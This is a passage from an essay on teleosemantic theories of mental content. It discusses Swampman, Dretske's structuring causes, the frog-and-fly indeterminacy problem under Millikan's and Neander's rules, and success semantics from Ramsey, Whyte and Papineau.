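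He adds that history is worth keeping in the account because nobody can work out how a complex system operates without asking what its parts were designed or selected to do. One could define watches without mentioning watchmakers, but this would be pointless because every actual watch has a maker. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since history could help us identify a function without being part of what makes it a function. A doctor may need a patient's travel history to diagnose malaria, but malaria is an infection with a parasite, however the patient caught it.

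### Kinds that depend on the past

Biology already classifies things by their history. A dog must be born of dogs, so an animal just like a dog that came about in some other way would not belong to the species. Swampman isn't human by this standard.

Millikan argues that, as a consequence, a science of human psychology would not apply to Swampman's states. She defines a real kind as a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about some of them by studying others. Davidson belongs to one such kind with the rest of us because of common descent, and to another with Swampman because of identical structure. It doesn't follow that the rest of us belong to a kind with Swampman. From the fact that humans salivate, we can infer that Davidson probably does, and therefore that Swampman probably does too. But this inference depends on Davidson, and no law or process connects humans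 in general with creatures from swamps.

Fodor held the opposite view, that science should classify things by their causal powers. Davidson and Swampman have the same causal powers, so Swampman's kidneys would belong with Davidson's. But the kidneys of people on dialysis would not belong with healthy kidneys, because they don't do what healthy kidneys do, and our patient's heart would not belong with other hearts. Biologists would have to give up their constant practice of classifying malfunctioning organs with healthy ones.

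The comparison with species is limited, because members of a species share ancestors, whereas eyes evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates. For a selected-effects theorist, both are eyes because each has a history of the same type. If creatures on another planet could have beliefs, then beliefs would also have to be defined by a type of history rather than by shared ancestry. It takes a further argument to show that a kind defined this way supports the inductions Millikan wants from a real kind.

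### Whether Swampman feels anything

The case gets harder when it concerns experience:

1. How things feel to a person at a given moment depends only on the person's physical state at that moment.
2. Swampman is in the state that Davidson was in. If Davidson was having a sensation of red, so is Swampman.
3. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it seems to him that he is seeing something red.
4. Its seeming so to him is an intentional state, and he has no history.

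Dretske rejected the first step. He thought experience depends on content, so Swampman, whose states have no content, has no experiences. This is consistent, but it means that if Swampman burned his hand and screamed, he would feel nothing, though a man with exactly the same brain would be in agony.

Others can accept the first two steps and deny that the sensation brings a seeming with it. Papineau's position allows this, since he holds that a state with the same conscious character could have represented something else or nothing at all. One could also say that things do seem red to Swampman, but that the seeming isn't true or false in the usual sense. This fits the traditional idea that we can't be wrong about how things seem to us, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but not the view that we can.

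### How the past could explain a movement

Suzy went to Graceland because she wanted to meet Elvis. An exact duplicate of her created by lightning would board the same bus. If the duplicate has no desires, it seems that the content of Suzy's desire made no difference to where she went. Selected effects are neither present nor causally active, and Bigelow and Pargetter describe a sceptic who assumes that functions, if there were any, would have to be both.

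Dretske answers in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by distinguishing two causes of a movement. When a room cools and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that an electrician connected the thermostat to the furnace. We need this past event to explain why the fall in temperature turns on the furnace instead of opening the garage door.

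In the jay, learning played the electrician's role by connecting an inner state to turning away. When the jay later sees a butterfly, the sight triggers this state, and the state's electrical properties make the bird turn away. Those properties are enough to explain how the muscles contract, but not why a state of this type is connected to turning away rather than to pecking. It is connected this way because it indicated monarchs when the jay was learning. So what the state was recruited to indicate helps explain the bird's behaviour, even though it exerts no force today.

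Critics can reply that the circuit took shape because the state *indicated* monarchs. Only as a result did the state acquire the function of indicating them, and so become capable of error. On this objection, indication explains the wiring, and content arises too late to explain it. Dretske could say that the same history gives the state its content and explains the wiring, and that content needs no further explanatory relevance. Whether this is enough depends on how strong a connection one expected between Suzy's desire and her trip.

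The answer is also limited to learned behaviour. Natural selection explains why there are frogs with a certain circuit, but Dretske did not think it explains why this particular frog has it, whereas the jay's own experience does explain why the jay has its circuit. He came to accept that innate states have content but denied that their content explains what the animal does. A person's passing belief that the train leaves at 9.14 raises a different problem, because no conditioning recruited it. Its influence on the person's walk to the station would have to be explained through the learned concepts that make it up.

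Historical facts may also be useful in other ways. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, accepts that selected functions lack the relevant causal efficacy but argues that physiologists still need them to explain how complex systems operate. Papineau thinks that content is needed to explain results outside the body, such as a lobster catch, rather than bodily movements. A fisherman who believes there are lobsters in a bay puts his traps there, and if the belief is true he catches some. But a fisherman created by lightning would catch them too, and Papineau grants that present patterns of success don't strictly require a past.

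Dretske's explanation has its own gap, even in the case that suits it best. The explanation depends on what the jay's state was recruited to indicate, but monarchs and black and orange wings appeared together while the jay was learning. If the jay later refuses a harmless butterfly with the same markings, the history described so far doesn't settle whether it has made a mistake.

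## Finding the one content that a function supports

The difficulty with the jay and look-alike butterflies is common. A history of selection usually fits several descriptions of what a state is for, and which occurrences count as mistakes depends on the description. To derive a content from a function, teleosemantics needs a rule for choosing among these descriptions. The best-known rules, from Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, differ on whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake.

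### Bacteria that steer by magnets

In 1986 Dretske described the problem in a creature much simpler than a jay. Some marine bacteria die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down to the sediment, where there is little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can make them swim up to their death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and the bacteria's swim upward looked like an example.

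By then Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, the bar magnet makes them misrepresent. But if their function is to indicate the local magnetic north, they have worked perfectly and the bacteria were just unlucky. Selection favoured both effects, because earlier magnetosomes led bacteria away from oxygen only by pointing to the local magnetic north.

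Giving the bacteria a second sense wouldn't settle which content their state has. If they could also find the sediment by its dim light, their state's function might be to indicate low oxygen, but it might equally be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske concluded that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing if its states are to have content. A dog, for example, can learn to recognise its owner's arrival from footsteps, then from the sound of a new car or the rattle of a gate. The list of signs has no fixed end, so the state's function can't be to detect a list of signs instead of the owner. Barry Loewer objected that the list ends when the dog dies, and he wasn't sure that adding the signs the dog could have learned would solve the problem. The requirement also rules out error in innate perception. Dretske later dropped it as a condition on having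 content, which left him without an explanation of how innate states could represent distant things.

His strict notion of indication causes a separate problem. Selection can favour only what some ancestors actually did. If a cell's firing indicates a fly only when it guarantees one, the cell can't have fired without a fly while selection was giving it the function of indicating flies. Fodor doubted that such error-free periods occur often enough.

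### Three ways for a function to leave content open

The bacteria illustrate several difficulties, and solving one may not help with the others. Dretske was mainly worried about distality. The bacteria reached the sediment by responding to a magnetic field, just as a frog finds a fly by responding to a pattern on its retina. Appealing to function doesn't rule out the pattern as what the frog's state represents, because a visual system that evolved to respond to flies also evolved to respond to the patterns they cast.

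Fodor's main complaint was about properties that always occur together. Suppose that in the frog's habitat all flies, and nothing else, were small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would then have been just as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor inferred that we may describe the cell's function either way, in which case its content depends on which description we choose.

The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts thump whenever they pump, but selection favoured only the pumping. Likewise, if only one of two properties made a difference to the frog's ancestors, the cell's function concerns that property.

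Fodor then turned to properties that necessarily occur together. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, yet a person can think about the sides without thinking about the angles. The Stanford entry replies that if the two properties have different causal powers, selection can distinguish them. If they have the same powers, they may be a single property, and the difference lies in the thoughts, since one contains the concept of a side and the other the concept of an angle. This is a fair answer for a theory of what thoughts refer to, but another theory must explain how the mind puts complex concepts together.

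Neander pointed out in 1995 that causes can leave the content open too. She imagined a gene that selection favoured in antelopes because of a chain of effects:

1. It altered the shape of their haemoglobin.
2. Their blood took up more oxygen.
3. They could move to higher ground.
4. They found richer pasture there in summer.
5. They were better fed and healthier.
6. They survived longer and had more offspring.

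We could say that the altered haemoglobin is for taking up oxygen, for reaching high pasture or for having offspring. All these effects helped to spread the gene, so none of them is a mere side effect like the thumping of the heart. The frog's detector has a similar history. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog to catch them, get nourishment and leave more offspring. The problem of choosing one effect as the function would remain even if many small, dark things in the pond were inedible, because it doesn't depend on any properties always occurring together.

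### The experiments behind the frog

Philosophy's frog example comes from a laboratory study, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that made each fibre most active, and then for the feature of that stimulus that mattered, so that changing anything else had little effect. They found four types of fibre, which mostly responded to local patterns in the light rather than to its brightness.

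One type, the convexity detectors, responded best when a dark object smaller than the patch of the scene the fibre covered entered that patch, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. Changing the lighting or moving the background, such as a picture of grass and flowers, made no difference, and the background alone produced no response. The frog isn't looking for bugs as such, though Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". In *Perception Lecture Notes*, Heeger quotes their observation that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

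From the late 1960s, the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert did more tightly controlled experiments with toads. He put a toad in a glass cylinder, moved black cardboard shapes around it, and counted how often the toad turned towards them, which is its first step in catching prey. The toad turned often towards a thin bar moving lengthwise, like a worm, and lengthening the bar made the toad turn more often, up to a limit. When the bar stood on end and moved sideways, lengthening it made the toad turn less often, and the toad soon almost stopped responding. The toad also turned towards small squares but avoided large ones.

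Ewert then recorded from cells in the optic tectum, the main visual area of the toad's midbrain. Cells of a type called T5.2 fired most for the worm-like bar, less for a square and least for the upright bar, which roughly matched the order of the toad's behavioural responses.

A toad without its tectum no longer turned towards prey. After damage to a neighbouring region at the back of the thalamus, a toad tried to catch almost anything that moved, including large objects it would normally have avoided, and its T5.2 cells lost their preference for worm-like shapes. Frogs with damage to the thalamus will also snap at an experimenter's hand or even at their own limbs.

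These experiments show that a T5.2 cell responds to worm-like movement whether or not the moving thing is edible. Philosophers on both sides accept this but disagree about whether a state represents what sets it off.

### Millikan's consumer rule

Millikan distinguishes the producer of a representation, the mechanism that makes it, from the consumer, which uses it to guide behaviour. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive for cover. The beaver that splashes is the producer, and those that dive are the consumers. Papineau applies the same distinction to vervet monkeys. A monkey that hears a leopard alarm climbs a tree, and the call represents the circumstance in which doing so would help it survive.

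Within the frog, the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching system is a consumer. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, sets out an idealised version of how such systems succeeded in the past. In a slightly shortened form:

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of view.
2. It casts an image on the retina.
3. The nervous system produces a state that varies with the speck's position and speed.
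4. The state makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue.
5. The frog catches the speck and swallows it.
6. The speck is an insect, which nourishes the frog and helps it to reproduce.

Millikan finds the content by first asking what the consumer does that explains why such consumers exist now. In the frog, the consumer is the prey-catching system, and it feeds the frog. She then asks how the state had to correspond to the world for the system to do this. The frog got fed only when there was food where it snapped, so the state represents that there is frog food there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

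The rule doesn't require the state to have been reliable, only to have coincided with food often enough for the prey-catching system to benefit. The rule also seems to solve the distality problem, since retinal images don't nourish frogs. But a frog can't normally find food unless the food casts an image on its retina, so the image may also be among the conditions that the frog's success required.

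Oxygen and gravity raise a similar worry. No frog ever caught a fly without them, yet the state doesn't seem to mean "food, in the presence of oxygen". Millikan replies that the content includes only conditions that vary with the state according to a rule. The food's location changes as the state changes, while oxygen is always present. Souza Filho (2024), in *A Teleosemantic Response to Burge's Attack on Semantic Reductionism*, similarly answers that selection favoured the producer for making states that correspond to food and not to oxygen. This excludes oxygen but not the image on the retina, which varies with the state even more closely than the food does.

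Success can also depend on conditions that differ from one snap to the next. A diseased fly could kill the frog, and so could a nearby crow. Critics have argued that the rule makes the state represent uninfected food with no crow nearby and nothing else that could prevent success.

### The kimu and the snorf

In 1992 Paul Pietroski imagined a species to test this kind of theory. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. At dawn, predators called snorf hunt in the valley below. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads only for this reason.

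By the consumer rule, B means that there are fewer snorf this way, because the kimu benefited when B led them to places without snorf. Seeing red never did them any good, so by this rule B doesn't represent red, although it seems natural to say that it does. But a kimu of today may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. It would eagerly walk into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there.

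Millikan accepts the result. She replies that we must distinguish the properties that a state represents from those that cause it. She suggests that a tortoise can think that there is chow this way. Nutritiousness is invisible, so it can't be what acts on the tortoise's eyes. If states could represent only the properties that cause them, no animal could see something as food.

Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that contents should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing a sunrise. But seeing a sunrise is reason enough to climb a hill, and the kimu's eagerness to join the snorf under the flag makes no sense if they are trying to avoid snorf. A defender would have to say that red things badly mislead the kimu about where the snorf are.

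We could instead ask which content is more useful to the scientists who study such animals. *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes this test because philosophers' intuitions about frogs are a poor guide. Neander thinks the test favours contents about visible features. Standard theories of vision hold that the brain represents an object's visible surface before it represents anything hidden, so a perceptual state that represents only nutrition wouldn't fit these theories. Withrington's *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) draws on the study of animal behaviour for what he calls a causal-behavioural theory. He has since argued that contents based only on benefit don't match what animals can perceptually recognise.

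This is a stronger objection than the intuition about the kimu, because it concerns what a content is supposed to explain. Knowing that a toad's state represents worm-like movement helps explain why the toad ignores an upright bar, while knowing that it represents food does not. But to explain why the toad is interested in worm-like things at all, we need to know that they are often edible. Both sides can accept this, since Neander treats the usefulness of the response as part of its evolutionary background and not as part of what the state represents.

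### Neander's producer rule

Millikan and Papineau have both argued that the nature of functions rules out a theory like Neander's. They say functions are effects for which something was selected, so a state's function must depend on what it brings about, not on what causes it. Neander answers that a system can have the function of *responding* to something, which means being caused by it to do something. For example, a visual system may have the function of going into a RED state in response to red. For Neander, a perceptual state represents a thing if the system that produces the state has the function of producing it in response to that thing.

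Millikan has another objection to theories on which perceptual systems have the function of carrying information. If information is a correlation between everyone's RED states and red things, no single visual system could have the function of ensuring it, because one person's visual system has no control over other people's RED states. Neander's rule avoids this objection because it relies on causes instead of correlations.

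Neander adds a clause to deal with distality. Let R be a perceptual state, S the system that produces it, C a candidate for its content, and P a nearer cause through which C acts. R represents C and not P if:

- selection favoured S for producing R in response to C, and
- if selection favoured S for producing R in response to both C and P, it favoured the response to P because this was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

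In the frog's case, the rule works like this:

1. Take food first. The frog's visual system can't detect nutrients, so no ancestral system had a disposition to respond to them. Selection can't favour a disposition that nothing has, so food fails the first condition.
2. The visual system did respond to small, dark, moving things, and this response helped the frog's ancestors. Small, dark, moving things therefore pass.
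3. The pattern on the retina also passes, because the system responded to it too.
4. The system responded to the moving things by responding to the pattern. It didn't respond to the pattern by responding to the moving things.
5. By the second condition, the state therefore represents a small, dark, moving thing, and not a pattern on the retina.

The means-end clause uses a difference that correlation alone can't capture. The cell's firing is more tightly linked to the retinal pattern, but this doesn't favor the pattern as the content, because the response to the pattern was only a means.

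The clause always selects the more distant of two causes that meet the first condition, so the first condition must rule out causes that are too distant to be the content. For example, a speck is there because an egg hatched in the pond, so the theorist must show that frogs didn't evolve to respond to the egg. Bergman notes that Marc Artiga and Peter Schulte have criticised Neander's attempt to make content determinate.

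The rule still leaves room for error, although not for the error that philosophers usually attribute to the frog. The table compares the verdicts. (The moth is an invented case.)

| What the frog snaps at | If the state means "frog food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A small, dark pellet that someone flicks past | Mistake | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the thalamus | Mistake | Mistake |
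| A pale moth that it can eat, after the same damage | Correct | Mistake |

Neander holds that the frog saw the pellet accurately and was unlucky in what it swallowed. This is somewhat plausible, since a person who eats a convincing wax apple has also seen its colour and shape accurately. But the person has mistaken the wax for a real apple, and the producer rule has more difficulty explaining this mistake.

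The difficulty is clearest for thoughts about things with a hidden nature. Gold is an element, and fool's gold is a compound of iron and sulphur that looks like it. A prospector who takes a lump of fool's gold for gold is wrong, even if he couldn't tell the two apart. But if his concept represented only the features his eyes respond to, such as a yellow shine, he would be right. Some thoughts are also about things that can't cause them, and Millikan gives the example of thoughts about tomorrow.

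Neander answers that her rule covers only the states of sensory and perceptual systems, and that thoughts about gold or tomorrow get their contents in some other way. This protects the rule but leaves most human thoughts unexplained. A theorist would have to show how a mind that starts with shapes and colours arrives at a concept of gold that doesn't apply to everything that looks like gold.

### Combining information with success

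Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving food, a content that includes every property that helped the detector to spread. On this view, the state misrepresents the pellet, and the content also fits the way the frog finds its prey. But the frog cannot detect whether something is edible, so Neander's objection applies to this proposal too.

In 2007 Shea suggested adding a condition on input to a theory like Millikan's. A state would represent something only if it also carried information about it. The frog's state meets this condition for food, because a small, dark, moving thing in a pond is more likely than most things to be edible. B meets it for the absence of snorf, because red things are usually on hills. The condition excludes contents unconnected with what causes the state, but it doesn't determine whether the frog's state represents food or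 small, dark, moving things.

Shea's later work gives a way to choose among the candidate contents. A system exploits many correlations, but some of them explain its success only because of others. The frog's state correlates with small, dark, moving things, but this helps the frog only because such things are often food. The state also correlates with the retinal pattern, but this helps only because the pattern usually comes from an insect. The correlation with food explains how the frog gets nourishment, and this explanation doesn't depend on any further correlation, so by this standard the state represents food.

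The content of the frog's state depends on which success we want to explain. If it is getting nourishment, the right content is food. If it is getting a small, dark, moving thing into the mouth, the state's correlation with such things explains that success directly, whether or not they are edible. Frogs got nourishment by getting such things into their mouths, and selection favoured both outcomes. Neander's antelope problem therefore arises again as the question of which outcome in the chain is the frog's task.

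### Whether a frog's state needs one content

Perhaps no fact settles which single content a function supports. Dennett holds that when we say what a mechanism is for, we are already interpreting it, as we do when we attribute beliefs and desires to a person. He imagined moving some frogs to a zoo without flies, where keepers send food pellets past them. The frogs thrive, and after many generations their eyes have survived because they help the frogs catch pellets. At some point we may want to say that the frogs' visual state now means "pellet". Dennett thinks no further fact determines when its meaning changes. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000), Millikan attributes to him the view that there is always some freedom in interpreting the purposes of nature and of the creatures it produces. She relies on natural selection as much as he does and was puzzled that they had reached such different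 conclusions about meaning.

Dennett's position is a problem for anyone looking for original intentionality, because if the content of the frog's state depends on how we choose to read the frog's history, that content depends on our minds. But indeterminacy doesn't have to come from an interpreter. For example, the border between a hill and the surrounding plain is vague, even though nobody's choice made the hill.

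Bergman defends a view of this kind, on which a state can really have several contents at once. The frog's state represents both that there is a speck and that there is an insect. Each content is a respect in which the present case can resemble past successful cases. When a pellet goes by, the state is right about the speck and wrong about the insect. The contents don't compete, since both a speck and an insect are more likely when the frog is in this state, and in a normal pond snapping makes sense in either case.

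The view faces two difficulties. A belief that is correct in one respect and mistaken in another is hard to classify as true or false, because truth seems to be all or nothing. Bergman suggests that correctness for a state like the frog's may not be the same thing as truth. The list of contents may also become too long, because every past success also fits the description "an insect before next Tuesday or a pellet afterwards", which is as artificial as quus. Bergman excludes such contents by distinguishing natural from artificial resemblances. He does not analyse this distinction, but thinks many other parts of philosophy need it too.

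Millikan returned to the case in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024) and objected to the idea that the success of teleosemantics depends on whether it can give one definite answer about the frog. Bergman cites the article as a departure from Millikan's view in 1991, when her answer was closer to "insect" than to "speck".

The determinacy test is less demanding for frogs than for people. When a cell fires and the frog's tongue shoots out, nothing we know about frogs requires us to assign a single content to what happened. But a person can believe that there is a small, dark, moving thing on the table while doubting that it is edible, so a theory that treats these thoughts as the same fails.

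Papineau has argued that we should expect this difference between frogs and people. A frog has no desire for food that is separate from its response to specks, so nothing in it determines whether its state is there to bring about catching the speck, having offspring or some step in between. A person who wants something to eat does have a separate desire for food. If we can say what that desire is for without first knowing what the person believes, we can ask what must be true of the thing on the table for eating it to satisfy the desire.

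## Getting goals and truth conditions from successful action

If we knew what a person wanted, we might work out what she believes from what would make her actions succeed. Someone who wants food and walks to the fridge will get it only if there is food in the fridge, so perhaps she believes that there is.

In 1927 Frank Ramsey described a chicken that stops eating a kind of caterpillar after bad experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey proposed that this makes the chicken's state a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 Jamie Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. On his theory, known as success semantics, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on it will fulfil the desire behind them, whichever desire that is.

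A hungry person who believes there is soup in the fridge will go and look, but any food would satisfy her. Someone with the same belief who has promised soup to a guest will also go to the fridge, but only soup will do. The belief is about soup rather than food in general because soup makes both trips succeed.

Like Millikan's consumer rule, success semantics explains a state's content by what the state is used for, not by what causes it. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, notes that a plastic ice cream or a hologram can cause the belief that there is an ice cream ahead. Neither will satisfy a desire for ice cream, so the belief is false in both cases. He adds that desires have their own disjunction problem. Acting on a desire for ice cream may also produce sticky fingers, so a desire can't simply be for whatever results from it.

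On this theory, truth also helps explain success. We can explain why Suzy went to Graceland by citing what she wanted and believed, but to explain why someone who wants an ice cream gets one, we must add that her belief about where to find it was true. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that if truth is by definition what makes actions succeed, it is too close to success to explain it. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* defends the view that content can still explain success. It does seem informative to learn that a trip to the fridge worked because there was food there, even if that fact is also the belief's truth condition.

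### One equation with two unknowns

An action succeeds when it fulfils a desire, and the contents of desires need explaining just as those of beliefs do. Defining a desire's content as whatever would result from acting on it if the relevant beliefs were true is circular, because it uses truth to explain fulfilment after using fulfilment to explain truth. Papineau compares this to solving a single equation with two unknowns.

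Suppose Ann presses the left button on a drinks machine. One interpreter thinks she wants coffee and believes that the left button gives coffee. Another swaps coffee and tea in all her beliefs and desires.

| What comes out | If she wants coffee and expects coffee | If she wants tea and expects tea |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Belief true, desire fulfilled | Belief false, desire frustrated |
| Tea | Belief false, desire frustrated | Belief true, desire fulfilled |

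Whatever comes out of the machine, both interpretations fit the principle that true beliefs lead to fulfilled desires. Something other than this principle must determine that she wants coffee.

### What ends a desire and reinforces the behaviour

Whyte thought that some desires are basic, and that a basic desire is for an outcome that would end the desire and make the person more likely to act the same way when she next has it. The second condition rules out outcomes like a hard blow to the stomach, which can end a desire for cherries but does not encourage anyone to repeat whatever led to the blow.

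Papineau doubts that either condition holds for desires in general. Eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, and people sometimes stop wanting grapes because they can't reach them. He also reports that years of buying chocolate at the corner shop have given him no desire to visit the shop for its own sake. The chocolate example is weaker, since Whyte needs only that success makes Papineau more likely to go there when he next wants chocolate. But someone who already knew the shop was the best place to go might be no more likely to go there after getting chocolate there.

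Whyte saw that people may not notice whether they have got what they wanted. If someone slips cherries into Prema's handbag, her desire to possess cherries is fulfilled, but this may not reinforce anything she did. If she wants real cherries and eats convincing imitations, her desire goes away and she returns to the same stall, although she never got what she wanted. Whyte therefore counted an outcome as fulfilling a desire only if it would still end the desire and reinforce the behaviour however much her perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what Prema wants. If any sharpening of the senses counts, a finer palate might change her desire by making her want only cherries of a certain acidity.

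Some defenders of success semantics start instead with urges for sensations, such as an urge for a cherry-like taste. Imitation cherries do satisfy that urge. But the first contents are then about the person's own sensations, and the theory still has to explain how mental states come to be about cherries.

Whyte planned to use basic desires to find the truth conditions of some beliefs, and then to use those beliefs to find the contents of all other desires. Chandler argues that the first step fails, because a belief's truth condition must guarantee the fulfilment of every desire the belief could combine with, not only the basic ones. In the soup example, hunger may be basic, but the desire to serve soup to a guest probably isn't, and without that desire we couldn't tell that the belief was about soup.

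### The effect a desire was selected to produce

Papineau keeps Ramsey's link between truth and success but takes the contents of desires from selection. A desire is for the effect that led past selection to favour the ability to form desires of that type. The selection can be natural selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with his fridge example:

1. Selection favoured a certain type of desire because it led people to get food.
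2. Getting food is therefore what satisfies the desire.
3. In someone who has the desire now, another inner state makes her go to the fridge.
4. Going there will satisfy the desire only if there is food in the fridge.
5. The inner state is therefore the belief that there is food in the fridge.

If the fridge is empty, her belief is false and her desire is frustrated. The argument is not circular, because its first step involves only effects and selection. It also allows for desires that never lead to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its discussion of desire that a state can have the function of producing an outcome without disposing its owner to pursue it. An idle wish to be in Lisbon could therefore have an aim.

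Papineau's main argument for the theory is that it explains an otherwise mysterious fact. People who want ice cream probably differ in the physical details of their brains, yet those with true beliefs tend to get ice cream. Selection would explain how such different states came to have the same result. A sceptic could reply that we call them all desires for ice cream only because they lead to getting it. But that doesn't explain how anyone came to have a state that can bring about one outcome in so many ways.

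The theory has more trouble when a desire's object differs from its evolutionary benefit. The desire for sex spread because sex led to babies, but many people want sex and not babies. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau answers with Neander's idea of a specific function. The heart helps supply the body with oxygen, but its own job is to pump, and it can do that even if the lungs fail. Similarly, a desire for water has done its job once water is in the body, even if the stomach malfunctions. On this view, the desire for sex has done its job when sex occurs, whatever happens afterwards.

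This explains why the content of thirst needn't extend as far as having babies, but the theory also has to rule out content that is too immediate, such as moving the legs, which may be the first thing thirst produces. A defender could say that the movements differ from one occasion to the next, and that getting water is the first result they were all selected to bring about.

Papineau also suggests that a desire is for whatever it leads us to pursue whether or not we believe that getting it will lead to anything further. For example, people still want chocolate after they accept that more of it won't help them pass on their genes. This test is a good way to find out what someone wants, but it relies on what she believes, so it can't be what gives desires their content if that content is to be explained before the content of beliefs.

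### Desires that are new, harmful or out of reach

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several desires that are hard to explain by selection. The table also shows whether Whyte's account of basic desires can explain them.

| Desire | What would end it and reinforce the behaviour | What it was selected to produce |
|---|---|---|
| For sex, not babies | Sex | Sex, and through it babies |
| To smoke | Smoking | Nothing, unless learning selected it |
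| To dance around a magnolia tree with carrots for horns | Perhaps the dance | Nothing, if nobody has wanted it before |
| For rain tomorrow | Rain may end it, but no behaviour led to the rain | Nothing, because wanting rain has no effect on the weather |
| To be immortal | Nothing, because no moment completes it | Nothing, because it has never made anyone immortal |

Whyte's conditions concern what would happen, so a desire can have content without a history. On Papineau's theory, the first person to want the magnolia dance would have a desire with no content, because no earlier desire of that type had any effects. Whyte's conditions also suit harmful desires, such as the desire to smoke, since cigarettes strongly reinforce whatever leads to smoking. Papineau could appeal to learning in this case, if the effects of early cigarettes helped to preserve the desire.

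Neither account deals directly with the desire for rain. Whyte could say that someone who wants rain and believes that dancing will bring it will dance, and will get rain if her belief is true. But that explanation takes the content of the belief for granted, and Chandler objects that Whyte has no way to determine that content.

### Building new desires from familiar concepts

The usual reply is that simple concepts get their contents first, and people then combine them into new desires, much as speakers combine familiar words into new sentences. For example, someone who wants water for her garden and believes that it is raining puts out a bucket. She gets water only if it is raining, so beliefs like this could help give the concept RAIN its content. She can then combine RAIN with a concept of tomorrow and want rain tomorrow, though no such desire has ever caused rain. The magnolia dance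 works in the same way.

Papineau accepts that beliefs are composed of concepts, for a reason that doesn't depend on odd desires. Snow is white and grass is green, so both facts hold whenever an action based on the belief that snow is white succeeds. If we consider only the belief as a whole, we can't tell which fact is its truth condition. We also have to consider what the concept SNOW contributes to other beliefs, such as the belief that there is snow on the road.

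The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the combinatorial reply may be ad hoc. A theorist would have to justify treating the desire to blow up a plane with a shoe explosive as a combination of concepts while treating the belief that there is food in the fridge differently. The snow example largely answers this objection because it gives a reason to treat all beliefs as combinations.

But this creates a new difficulty for a theory that began with whole desires. If the desire for food is also a combination, its content depends on the concept FOOD, but the fridge argument derived that content directly from the effect that selection favoured. Papineau can say that FOOD first got its content from its role in whole beliefs and desires, and that people later used it in new ones. He then needs enough whole states with a suitable history to fix the content of each concept. He must also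 give up the claim that every desire is for what it was selected to produce, since the desire for rain tomorrow was not selected to produce anything. A theorist could avoid these demands by giving simple concepts functions of their own, but then the explanation of content would no longer start with desires.

### From guaranteed success to likelier success

Simon Blackburn objected in 2005 that a true belief never guarantees success. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) discusses someone who correctly believes that there are cookies in the cupboard but fails to get them because she is wrong about where the cupboard is. The standard answer is to treat her beliefs together, like simultaneous equations. Her cookie belief contributes to many actions, each of which also depends on a different set of other beliefs, and its truth condition is what it contributes to the success of them all.

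This doesn't help if all her beliefs are true and the cupboard is locked. Whyte replied that she also believes that nothing will get in her way, and that this belief is false. Nanay thinks the reply fails however we understand the extra belief. If people need the belief in order to act, it is too weak, because people often try things that they think only might work. If it is defined as whatever belief would make success certain when added to the others, then the claim that true beliefs guarantee success is trivial.

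Someone with true beliefs can also fail by reasoning badly about what to do, so the theory must require valid reasoning. But valid reasoning is reasoning that preserves truth, and truth is what the theory is meant to explain. Papineau avoids this circle by giving the mechanism of inference its own biological function, but Whyte can't, because his theory doesn't use biological functions.

Blackburn's own version drops the guarantee and starts with the parts of thoughts. Part of a thought refers to a thing if, when actions based on thoughts containing that part succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. This fits well with the combinatorial reply. But getting the cookies also depends on the floor holding firm, so Blackburn has to exclude background conditions, as Millikan had to exclude oxygen and gravity.

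Nanay limits the theory to the states that immediately guide movement, which he calls pragmatic representations. To pick up an apple, a person must represent its position, size and weight. He argues that these states aren't beliefs, and cites a demonstration in which people throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first, then adapt. When they take the goggles off, they miss again, although their beliefs about where the basket is haven't changed.

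On Nanay's account, a pragmatic representation is correct under the condition that makes the action it guides more likely to succeed, regardless of the person's other mental states. For a state that guides grasping an apple, the condition concerns things such as the apple's location and width. Nanay accepts that the same state would guide a slap aimed at Archibald Leach and one aimed at Cary Grant, who were the same man. Such states therefore lack the intensionality of belief, and he leaves beliefs for another theory to explain.

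González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that obstacles the agent doesn't know about are still a problem for Nanay's version and for another by Jerome Dokic and Pascal Engel. Suppose a hidden magnet will pull a metal cup two centimetres to the left as someone reaches for it. She will miss the cup if she represents its position correctly, but succeed if she mistakenly represents it as two centimetres further left. Nanay's version also takes the action's goal for granted. Someone who knocks the apple off the table has failed only if they were trying to grasp it.

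### If every perceptual content were settled

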